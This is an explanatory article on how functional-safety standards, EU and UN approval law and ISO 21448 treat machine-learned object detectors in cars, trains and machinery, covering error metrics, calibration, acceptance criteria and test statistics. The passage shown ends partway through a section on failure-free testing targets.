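# Certifying machine-learned perception in vehicles and machinery: what safety standards ask for on uncertainty, reliability and monitoring

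## Why a trained detector does not fit the usual proof of safety

An object detector is a trained model, almost always a neural network, that takes a camera image or a laser point cloud and outputs boxes, class labels and confidence scores for the objects in it. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians, driverless trains use them to find obstacles on the track, and robot cells use them to find people who have come too close to a moving arm. Before such a machine goes into use, its maker normally has to show that the electronics and software protecting people are dependable enough. Engineers do this with an established method called functional safety, which they developed for relays, sensors, controllers and hand-written programs. Trained detectors fit this method badly, partly because of how the standards treat software and partly because of what a detector's output means.

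### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical, electronic and software parts. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and several industries have their own: ISO 26262 for cars, three European standards for railways, and either IEC 62061 or ISO 13849 for machinery.

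The worked example in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When a worker lifts the cover to clean the blade, a circuit cuts the motor and applies a brake. A hazard analysis determines what this safety function must do, for example that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm and the blade must stop within one second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function must be, based on how bad the injury could be (a bruise or an amputation) and how often someone lifts the cover.

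IEC 61508 expresses the required dependability as a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level has a numerical band, shown below as given in Lundteigen (2026), *Functional Safety*. The middle column applies to functions that work continuously or that the machine needs at least once a year, which includes nearly everything a detector does. The right-hand column applies to functions needed less often.

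| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous operation. The standard also sets stricter design rules for higher levels because, as Lundteigen explains, the failure rates leave out some types of failure and give little guidance on how to write software or organise the work.

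Carmakers use a different scale, set out in ISO 26262. They rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the driving situation arises (exposure) and by whether the driver could still avert the harm (controllability). The three ratings give either an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding, or the label QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies these ratings to a camera perception module. It rates a failure to detect objects in unseen conditions as potentially fatal. It puts late detection in the worst controllability class, because the driver would have no time to take over, and phantom obstacles one class better, because a driver might regain control.

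### Failure rates for hardware, rules for software

Once a safety function has its level, the developers have to show that the design reaches it. The standards distinguish two kinds of failure for this purpose, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives ISO 26262's definitions. Random hardware failures occur unpredictably during a part's life and follow a probability distribution. Systematic failures have a definite cause, which can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation.

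Engineers can treat random failures statistically because parts such as capacitors have known failure rates, which can be combined for a whole circuit. ISO 26262 limits the combined rate to 100 failures per billion hours for ASIL B and C, and to 10 for ASIL D, according to the chipmaker Texas Instruments (2020). The calculation excludes systematic failures.

Software has only systematic failures. It does not wear out, and a program in the same state gives the same output for the same input. If an input crashes it once, that input will crash it again until someone fixes the fault, so a failure rate per hour would measure how often the input occurs, not any decay in the program. ISO 26262 therefore sets no failure rate for software. It relies instead on the idea that enough rigour in development will reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which Salay and Czarnecki (2018) call the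 safety assurance principle in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They count 83 methods in the standard's software part, including coding guidelines, design reviews, fault-tolerant architectures and several kinds of test. The higher the ASIL, the more strongly the standard recommends the demanding methods.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes a good argument for this arrangement. It holds that measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the design problems that cause the failures. A programmer who finds a bug should fix it rather than record it as part of a failure rate. But developers cannot fix a detector in this sense, because after retraining it will make somewhat different mistakes.

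### What a detector outputs and how it errs

For each object it finds, a detector outputs the corners of a box, a class such as "pedestrian", and a score between 0 and 1. It may produce hundreds of boxes for one image, most with very low scores, and the system discards those below a chosen operating threshold. The detector can still miss an object, report one that is not there, give a real object the wrong class, or put the box in the wrong place. For an emergency brake, a missed pedestrian is usually the most dangerous error, but braking for a pedestrian who is not there can cause a rear-end collision, and a misplaced box can make a person in the vehicle's path appear to be beside it.

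Counting a detector's errors requires a rule for when a predicted box is correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector outputs a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), evaluators often set the threshold at 0.5, which would make this box correct. With a threshold of 0.75, the same box would count as a false detection and the pedestrian as missed.

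Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose a tiny test set contains five pedestrians and the detector outputs six boxes, here in order of score:

| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
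| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | yes | 0.67 | 0.80 |

At an operating threshold of 0.5, the system keeps four boxes. Precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60, so it misses two of the five pedestrians. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 recovers one of them but adds another false alarm. The other has no box at any score, so changing the threshold cannot fix that miss.

Average precision condenses the table into one number. The simplest version adds up the precision at each correct detection and divides by the number of real objects, which here gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 5 ≈ 0.68. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over classes. If the same detector scored 0.85 on cars, its mAP would be about 0.77. Researchers rank detectors by mAP, but it is of little use to a safety engineer because it combines results from all thresholds, while the vehicle runs at one. It also counts a distant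 pedestrian on the pavement as much as one in front of the bumper.

### Failing with nothing broken

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian half hidden by an umbrella, and the car does not brake. The camera works, the processor calculates correctly and the program matches its design, so there is no fault to find. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and the scope of its software part, as given on the website of the British standards body BSI, excludes the nominal performance of systems. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) concludes that the standard cannot account for a component's inability to comprehend its surroundings. Engineers call such a limit a functional insufficiency, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers it.

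The rules for software bugs do not fit the miss well either, because they presuppose a complete specification against which to check the program. Salay and Czarnecki point out that nobody has one for "pedestrian". People learn the category partly from examples, which is why developers train a model. The training set cannot serve as the specification, because it covers finitely many cases and may not represent real road conditions. One of the safety goals that Pavlitska and her co-authors derive is reliable detection in "previously unseen driving scenarios", which is sensible, but a tester cannot turn it into a list of cases.

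Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of ISO 26262's verification and testing could still be applied, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. With readable code but no specification, about half of each kind still applies. With a specification but an unreadable model, 97% of testing still applies but only 26% of verification, since nobody can usefully inspect millions of learned weights line by line. A neural detector has neither a specification nor a readable model. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, note that the output can be wrong even when the developers have followed a reliable process in full. That removes the link between rigour and safety on which the software rules depend.

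If the safety argument cannot rest on the development process, it has to rely more on measured error rates. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) defend this step in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. They agree that a trained component fails systematically, but argue that some of its faults will certainly remain. Because the inputs it meets on the road vary randomly, one can estimate how often those that activate the faults will occur. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs, with a limit of 0.002 on the probability that it misses a sign without giving a warning. At that rate, 100,000 test images with stop signs would yield 200 such misses on average. To claim with 99.99% confidence that the component meets the limit, the tester must see fewer than 149.

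The claim holds only if the images are correctly labelled and represent what the vehicle will meet. The calculation also treats each image as an independent trial, so 100,000 frames from a few drives would not be enough. Allowing for use outside the tested conditions lowers the limit further. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there, so if 0.05% of its use falls outside, the limit for the test drops from 0.002 to about 0.0015.

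A figure like 0.002 is also far above the limits in the SIL table. Suppose a car passes two stop signs an hour and the detector judges each one from a single image. The detector then fails 0.004 times an hour, 400 times the upper limit for SIL 1. Other parts of the system, such as a map or a second sensor, would have to catch nearly all of these misses. Kläs and colleagues expect such measures to lower the risk, but every safety case for a detector has to establish by how much.

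### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

A detector attaches a score to every box, but that score can serve as the needed probability only if the detector is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Ordinary training does not ensure this. It adjusts the weights until the scores are high on the right answers in the training images, and a large network can reach very high scores on those images without being equally reliable on new ones. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) cites the finding of Guo and colleagues that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated.

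A high mAP does not show that a detector's confidence scores are accurate probabilities, because average precision depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table above would leave the result at 0.68.

The standard check sorts detections into bins by score and compares, in each bin, the average score with the share of correct boxes. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

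ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |precision_b − score_b|

where n_b is the number of detections in bin b and N the total. Suppose a detector outputs 200 boxes with scores around 0.9, of which 140 are correct, and 9,800 boxes with scores near zero, where the gap is only 0.01. The error is 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.014, which looks excellent, although the boxes at 0.9 are right only 70% of the time. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* lists this crowd of low-scoring detections as a drawback of the measure. The result also depends on the IoU bar, since a box that is "right" at 0.5 may be wrong at 0.75.

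Developers can adjust a detector's scores after training by fitting a correction on held-out data. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that this brought scores significantly closer to the probability of a correct prediction. However, the correction is specific to the conditions in which it was fitted. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Kuzucu and colleagues improved a detector's calibration on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made its bounding boxes less accurate. It also reports that Oksuz and colleagues set thresholds on one driving dataset and tested on another, where most of their detector's errors were missed objects.

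Confidence scores help least with missed objects. A missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no score, so even perfect calibration covers only the objects that the detector reported. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) observes that detectors output no probability that the road ahead is empty, which is the information a vehicle needs. Multiplying the probabilities of individual pixels can give a far too low figure. If each pixel in a region of 100,000 has a 0.9999 chance of being empty, the region's chance of being empty comes out at about 0.00005, even on a clear road. The researchers could correct the probabilities for regions of one size, reducing the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002, but at other sizes the error returned to roughly its old level. Guaranteeing a miss rate requires other tools, such as conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to build sets or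 boxes that contain the truth at a chosen rate.

### Which documents bind, and who certifies

IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use. They become binding when a law or contract refers to them, or when a maker claims to conform to them. Even then, only the normative parts are binding. In IEC 61508 these are parts 1 to 4, while parts 5 to 7 contain examples and guidance.

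| Kind of document | What it contains | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or regulation | Legal duties | Binding | EU AI Act |
| International standard | Requirements agreed by national committees | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it | IEC 61508, ISO 26262 |
| Technical specification | Requirements in a field not yet ready for a full standard | As above | IEC TS 62998-1 |
| Publicly available specification | Requirements or guidance issued quickly to meet a need, for a limited time | As above | ISO/PAS 8800 |
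| Technical report | Information, such as the state of the art | No requirements | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
| Guideline | Advice from a standards body, institute or industry group | No requirements of its own | AMLAS, a method for safety cases |

Specialists disagree on how the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, treats neural networks. Lundteigen writes that it does not permit artificial intelligence. Morikawa and Matsubara cite a narrower passage, a table that does not recommend AI for correcting faults. A detector with frozen weights that looks for people does not correct faults, so the table is hardly a ban on it. The larger obstacle, which both sources describe, is that such a model cannot meet the requirements for a clear specification and a verifiable design.

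A third edition of IEC 61508 is close. IEC (2026) lists the final vote as closed on 13 November 2026, with the text still in development. The software part will have a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sorts AI into three technology classes. The standard would apply to the first class on its own, and to the second only together with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For the third, the draft applies integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the algorithm. ISO 26262 is further behind, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* lists a part of its third edition as a working draft.

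Independent companies, such as Exida and the members of the German TÜV group, certify products, rather than IEC or its national committees. These companies assess the development process as well as the product. In one of Lundteigen's examples, TÜV SÜD's certificate for an ABB industrial safety controller covers hardware reliability, while a safety manual documents the work processes and restricts how customers may program the controller. In the process industry, independent assessors also review the complete installation before start-up and at intervals during its life.

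Certifying a component does not show that the machine around it is safe. A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the brake, and the draft third edition states that applying the standard to a part gives no final SIL for that part. A supplier could therefore sell a detector with evidence about its error rates and development, but the builder of the car, train or robot cell would still have to show that the complete function is safe enough. Approval authorities decide whether a car may go on the road, and they base that decision on law.

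## What approval law asks of automated vehicles and AI safety components

In the European Union, a carmaker needs type-approval from a national authority before it can sell a new model, and the approval covers every vehicle built to that design. Makers of machinery usually declare conformity themselves and must involve an outside body only for certain products. Trained detectors can fall under either system, and the EU's AI Act adds rules for AI in all industries. None of these laws sets a maximum miss rate for a detector.

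| Law | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Vehicles that drive without a driver | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping on motorways | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems in general | Approved in June 2026, not yet in force |
| EU Regulation 2023/1230 | Machinery and its safety components | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
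| EU AI Act | AI systems in all sectors | In force, but duties for high-risk AI in products start on 2 August 2028 |

### A fatality rate in a footnote

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is the EU's main law on driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking. The vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. Its definition of operational safety lists "false/missed detection" among the possible causes of hazards, so it covers a detector that misses a pedestrian without malfunctioning. But the performance requirement is only that the system detect relevant objects and events and respond to them "appropriately".

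The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, the level of risk below which the whole vehicle counts as reasonably safe. It has to consider accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art, where available. A footnote gives "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation", which "could be considered" when such vehicles first enter the market. The figure comes from EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The manufacturer "may use other metrics and method" if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

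The footnote is therefore an example, not a limit. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), non-binding guidance from the Commission's research service, confirms this reading. It states that the regulation prescribes no particular criterion or metric, and that a manufacturer could count deaths per kilometre or per trip instead. The manufacturer also chooses which existing transport service to compare its vehicle with, and must justify that choice.

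A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows five deaths per billion kilometres for a shuttle averaging 20 km/h, but only 1.25 for a coach averaging 80 km/h. A manufacturer of slow vehicles would therefore find the hourly limit easier to meet than a limit per kilometre based on faster traffic.

The footnote's figure concerns deaths involving the whole vehicle, so it isn't directly comparable to the similar-looking limits for safety integrity levels, which concern dangerous failures of one safety function (10⁻⁷ per hour separates SIL 2 from SIL 3). A detector can miss many pedestrians without a death, for instance because it finds them again in the next image. Converting one figure to the other requires assumptions about traffic and the rest of the vehicle, and ISO 21448 offers a method for this.

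A manufacturer also cannot confirm the figure by test driving before sale. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour requires about 30 million hours of driving without a death (−ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁷). The EU's scheme for small series allows 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. A fleet of that size, with each vehicle driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to drive that many hours.

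### What the authority checks before approval

Because test drives alone cannot show that a vehicle is safe, approval relies heavily on documents. The manufacturer has to submit a safety concept, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case and describes the measures that keep the vehicle safe whether or not a fault occurs. A hazard analysis has to support the concept and cover situations in which the system misinterprets its surroundings. The European Commission requires acceptance criteria for the vehicle overall and for each safety-relevant scenario, so good results on easy roads cannot make up for poor ones at pedestrian crossings.

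The authority, or a technical service working for it, makes spot checks. It assesses whether the argument is "understandable and logical", whether the manufacturer has taken the measures it describes, and whether the validation plans are robust enough. The most detailed analyses stay with the manufacturer, but the authority may inspect them there. It also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its processes for design, testing, suppliers and monitoring after sale. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval.

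The regulation also requires physical tests, and for these it sets numerical limits. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a visible pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h and a visible cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person at first, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. In a test for false alarms, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

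For road users who cut into the vehicle's lane, the regulation specifies when a collision must still be avoidable. Its published values follow from this formula:

TTC = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

TTC is the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in, and v is the difference in speed. For an ordinary vehicle with belted passengers, the braking deceleration β is 6 m/s², the time ρ to start braking is 0.1 seconds and the time τ to reach full braking is 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the threshold is 1.41 seconds. If the TTC is longer than that, the vehicle must avoid the collision, provided the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. This indirectly limits how long the detector may take to find a cyclist.

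Such tests can expose a bad system, but they reveal little about how often a fairly good one fails. A vehicle that fails the pedestrian test 26% of the time would still pass ten independent runs in a row about one time in twenty. The regulation also requires "adequate robustness" of perception in bad conditions and "sufficient test coverage", but sets no figure for either. The manufacturer has to use other evidence to satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains safe in untested conditions.

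The regulation's detailed rules on uncertainty concern simulation. A manufacturer that uses simulated tests must estimate the uncertainty in the input data, the model parameters and the model structure, then calculate how these affect the results. It should separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, and add safety margins where needed. The regulation mentions a "detection rate" only in these simulation rules, as one possible measure for comparing the simulator with reality. It sets no corresponding procedure for the detector itself and does not require the detector's confidence scores to match how often it is right. The application form has an entry for the uncertainty of the validation results but no prescribed method for calculating it.

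### Monitoring on the road

The vehicle has to recognise whether it is still within its operational design domain, the conditions for which its maker designed it. These include rain, snow, fog and the amount of light. If it reaches the edge of this domain, or a fault prevents it from driving, it must bring itself to a safe stop. This could protect a pedestrian in dense fog, but not one whom the detector misses on a clear day because of an umbrella. Under the regulation, manufacturers decide whether and how to monitor the detector's reliability.

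After sale, the European Commission requires three kinds of report:

- The manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay, including any in which a person needs medical assistance.
- Within a month, it must report certain other problems that it has to remedy, such as driving outside the design domain or failing to reach a safe stop when necessary.
- Once a year, it must submit figures per hour or kilometre and show that they are consistent with the safety performance assessed before approval.

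These reports can reveal that a vehicle is less safe than its manufacturer expected, but they are less useful for estimating a detector's miss rate. The vehicle records events such as emergency manoeuvres and collisions. If it fails to detect a pedestrian but happens to pass at a safe distance, it records no event. To find such misses, the manufacturer would have to search its own sensor data, for example by having people label a sample.

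The rules for valet parking come closest to a requirement on the detector. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added them in March 2026 and left the fatality footnote unchanged. The manufacturer has to specify the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object in various positions, for example behind a curve or just after the top of a ramp, and the vehicle has to stop for it. The authority sets the criteria for passing. The older rules for car parks call for special attention to children and prams, so a manufacturer could hardly choose an adult as its smallest object. The requirement covers the size of what the system can detect but does not limit how often detection may fail.

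The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) lifts the cap of 1,500 vehicles for valet parking by amending the approval rules for vehicles produced in unlimited series. The Commission chose valet parking first because systems ready for large-scale production already exist and new UN rules on steering and braking allow such vehicles to meet the EU's approval requirements.

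### The United Nations regulations

UN Regulation 157 covers a narrower function, automated lane keeping on motorways. *EU 2022/1426 & interpretation document and transition to large series* (2024), a presentation by DG GROW, the Commission's industry department, describes the driver under Regulation 157 as present but not engaged. The regulation does not cap the number of vehicles. As under the EU regulation, the authority audits the manufacturer's safety concept, and the manufacturer must monitor and report critical incidents. The EU regulation adopts Regulation 157's parameters for lane changes and for pedestrians on motorways.

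In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved much broader rules for automated driving systems, which are not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries with type-approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries to incorporate into their own law.

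After the forum's vote, the United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month objection period. The regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

Like the EU regulation, Regulation 185 relies mainly on evidence from the manufacturer. A co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data, as described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

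How strict this will be in practice depends partly on guidance that is still unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements and decide what evidence to provide. A separate UN group on AI in vehicles is still collecting definitions and examples, and is due to submit its reference document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

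### When machinery needs an outside assessor

For robots and other machines, the new law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the legislative calendar of the trade association AREA (2026). The regulation requires third-party assessment for the products on its first list, which include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the assessment covers only the built-in systems. Both entries cover only systems that ensure a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes too close.

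The regulation does not define "self-evolving", which matters because makers normally freeze a detector's weights before sale. A frozen network's behaviour changes only if someone installs a new version, so it does not evolve by itself in the ordinary sense of the word. If the legislators had meant every trained model, they could have written only "machine learning".

The argument for including frozen networks is based on the rule's purpose. An outside assessor is useful because a trained model has no complete specification and nobody can interpret its weights, and freezing the model changes neither of these things. Its behaviour also arguably evolved during training. The narrower reading, which excludes frozen networks, fits the wording better, but a maker that relies on it takes a legal risk until the Commission or a court settles the question. A detector that the maker retrains every month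 on data from customers' machines would be even harder to classify.

Even with frozen weights, a person detector sold as a protective device may still need an outside assessment. The regulation has a second list, which includes protective devices that detect people. Their makers may do the assessment themselves only if they follow harmonised standards (standards recognised under EU law) that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Without such a standard for trained detectors, an outside body would have to do the assessment.

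The rules for driverless vehicles avoid this difficulty because the authority assesses the driving system whether or not it contains a network that keeps learning. If it does contain one, the manufacturer must also document how the system processes the data.

### The AI Act's indirect reach

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The article does not prescribe a metric or a minimum, so a detector's maker might meet this requirement by reporting mean average precision, which is of little use for judging safety.

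Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars. An annex to the Act divides EU product laws into Sections A and B. The duties for high-risk AI apply alongside the product law for products under Section A, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B, which has included vehicle approval from the start. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, but a carmaker has no duty under Article 15 until such rules exist.

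Machinery was originally in Section A. The Commission proposed a package of changes in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Commission now has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

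The new machinery requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own duties for high-risk AI in products that remain in Section A start on the same date, a year later than originally planned. The European Parliament and Council say they delayed these duties mainly because standards and the national authorities needed to apply the law were late. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, makers may use those developed for the AI Act.

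*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but that the effect will depend on the Commission's new rules. That seems right. The Machinery Regulation may apply without those rules for up to 18 months after January 2027, although its general safety requirements will already cover a robot that fails to stop for a person.

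In its 2024 wording, the AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product law also requires a third-party assessment. If a detector with a frozen network needs no such assessment, its maker could argue that the new AI requirements do not apply to it either.

### Who should decide what is safe enough

Regulators have not set a single threshold because vehicles and their uses differ too much. Ciuffo and colleagues argue that a more suitable threshold can be derived for each use from the operating conditions, the country and the available data. The argument is even stronger for a detector, because a miss rate that is harmless in a slow shuttle with several independent sensors could be deadly in a fast car with one camera. A single legal limit for all detectors would be too strict for some vehicles and too lax for others, and it might discourage makers from adding a second sensor.

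The European Transport Safety Council objected to this approach when the Commission published its draft. It was concerned that manufacturers could set the acceptance criteria, and therefore the accepted level of safety, for their own vehicles, and it wanted authorities to set them instead. Manufacturers have an interest in a lenient comparison. An authority can reject a weak justification, but it has no binding figure to cite, and authorities in different countries may reach different conclusions.

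The need to treat each use separately does not fully answer this objection, because authorities could set a binding limit on deaths or serious injuries for each type of service and still let manufacturers decide how good each detector must be. The valet parking rules already partly work this way, since the manufacturer specifies the smallest object and the authority decides what counts as a pass.

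Under current law, approval depends heavily on the people who assess the safety concept. The European Commission requires them to be competent in ISO 26262 and in ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of ISO 21448. They have to rely on ISO/PAS 21448 for cases where a detector misses a person even though no part has failed.

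## ISO 21448: from acceptable risk on the road to a target for the detector

EU law still refers to ISO/PAS 21448, which ISO replaced in June 2022 with a full international standard, ISO 21448. The standard addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. It applies to functions that depend on a correct picture of the surroundings, from emergency braking to full automation, and explicitly covers weaknesses in AI algorithms.

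Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) report in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that UN Regulation 157 requires auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that a German ordinance accepts compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. They also found that the standard requires rather little. Its binding "shall" statements appear only in the short list of objectives in each clause, and the clauses on risk evaluation, triggering conditions and test strategy do not require anyone to quantify risk. The numerical method is in an annex that is not binding. A carmaker could therefore comply without calculating how often its detector may miss a pedestrian.

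### From glare to an accident

*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that fails to detect a pedestrian because of severe glare from oncoming traffic, although its perception system works as specified. In ISO 21448, the glare is a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. It activates a functional insufficiency of the detector, which outputs no box for the pedestrian. The car keeps its speed, which is the hazardous behaviour. Harm follows only if the pedestrian is in the car's path and nobody averts the collision.

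False detections fit the same model. In an example from ISO, an emergency braking system mistakes a highway sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

Developers first decide which hazardous events need further work. They consider severity and controllability, as in ISO 26262, but check only whether each is above zero and leave out how often the situation arises. If both are above zero, they must set an acceptance criterion. This includes functions that ISO 26262 would leave to ordinary quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hands-off driving function that switches on in unsuitable conditions. The paper's functional safety analysis assigned the function no integrity level because the driver remains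 responsible. Its SOTIF analysis found that severe injuries were possible and that drivers could not always prevent them, so the function still needed an assessment of its remaining risk.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know them and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to discover unknown hazardous scenarios and make known ones safe. Glare from a low sun is a known hazardous scenario, so the developers can test for it, improve the detector or restrict where the car may drive. A pedestrian in a costume that nobody on the team has imagined is an unknown one. The developers cannot write a test for it, so they can only look for such cases, for example in long test drives, and estimate how much risk remains.

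Putze and colleagues report that, besides a low average risk, the standard requires that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. A detector that regularly misses people in wheelchairs would fail this requirement even if such encounters were too rare to affect the average.

### Acceptance criteria, validation targets and performance targets

ISO 21448 uses three terms for what a vehicle or its parts must achieve. It defines two of them, but Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that it doesn't define the third, "performance target", which it uses for system elements.

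| Term | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | The level of risk that counts as reasonable for the vehicle | At most one accident in a given number of kilometres |
| Validation target | The test result that supports a claim to meet the criterion | No hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of a given length |
| Performance target | The error rate allowed for one element | At most one missed pedestrian in 100,000 encounters |

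Without that definition, a carmaker and its supplier may interpret the same miss rate differently. A rate of 1% could refer to images, pedestrians or encounters, and a detector that misses a person in 1% of images may still detect every person in time.

An acceptance criterion may be qualitative or quantitative. The standard mentions several established principles for setting one. They may require the new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, or to prevent more harm than it adds. They may also require developers to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or to keep it small compared with the natural death rate of the healthiest age group. These principles can lead to very different numbers. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* previews a stricter proposal, under which a whole fleet should have effectively no incidents. By comparison, the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷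 deaths per hour would allow 40 deaths if 100,000 cars each drove themselves for 400 hours a year over ten years.

### How much failure-free testing a target takes

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its detector misses fewer than a share a of pedestrians, and tests it on n independent encounters without a miss. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly a would pass such a test by luck with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, and a worse one would pass less often. The tester chooses an error probability d, usually 5%, and requires

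(1 − a)ⁿ ≤ d

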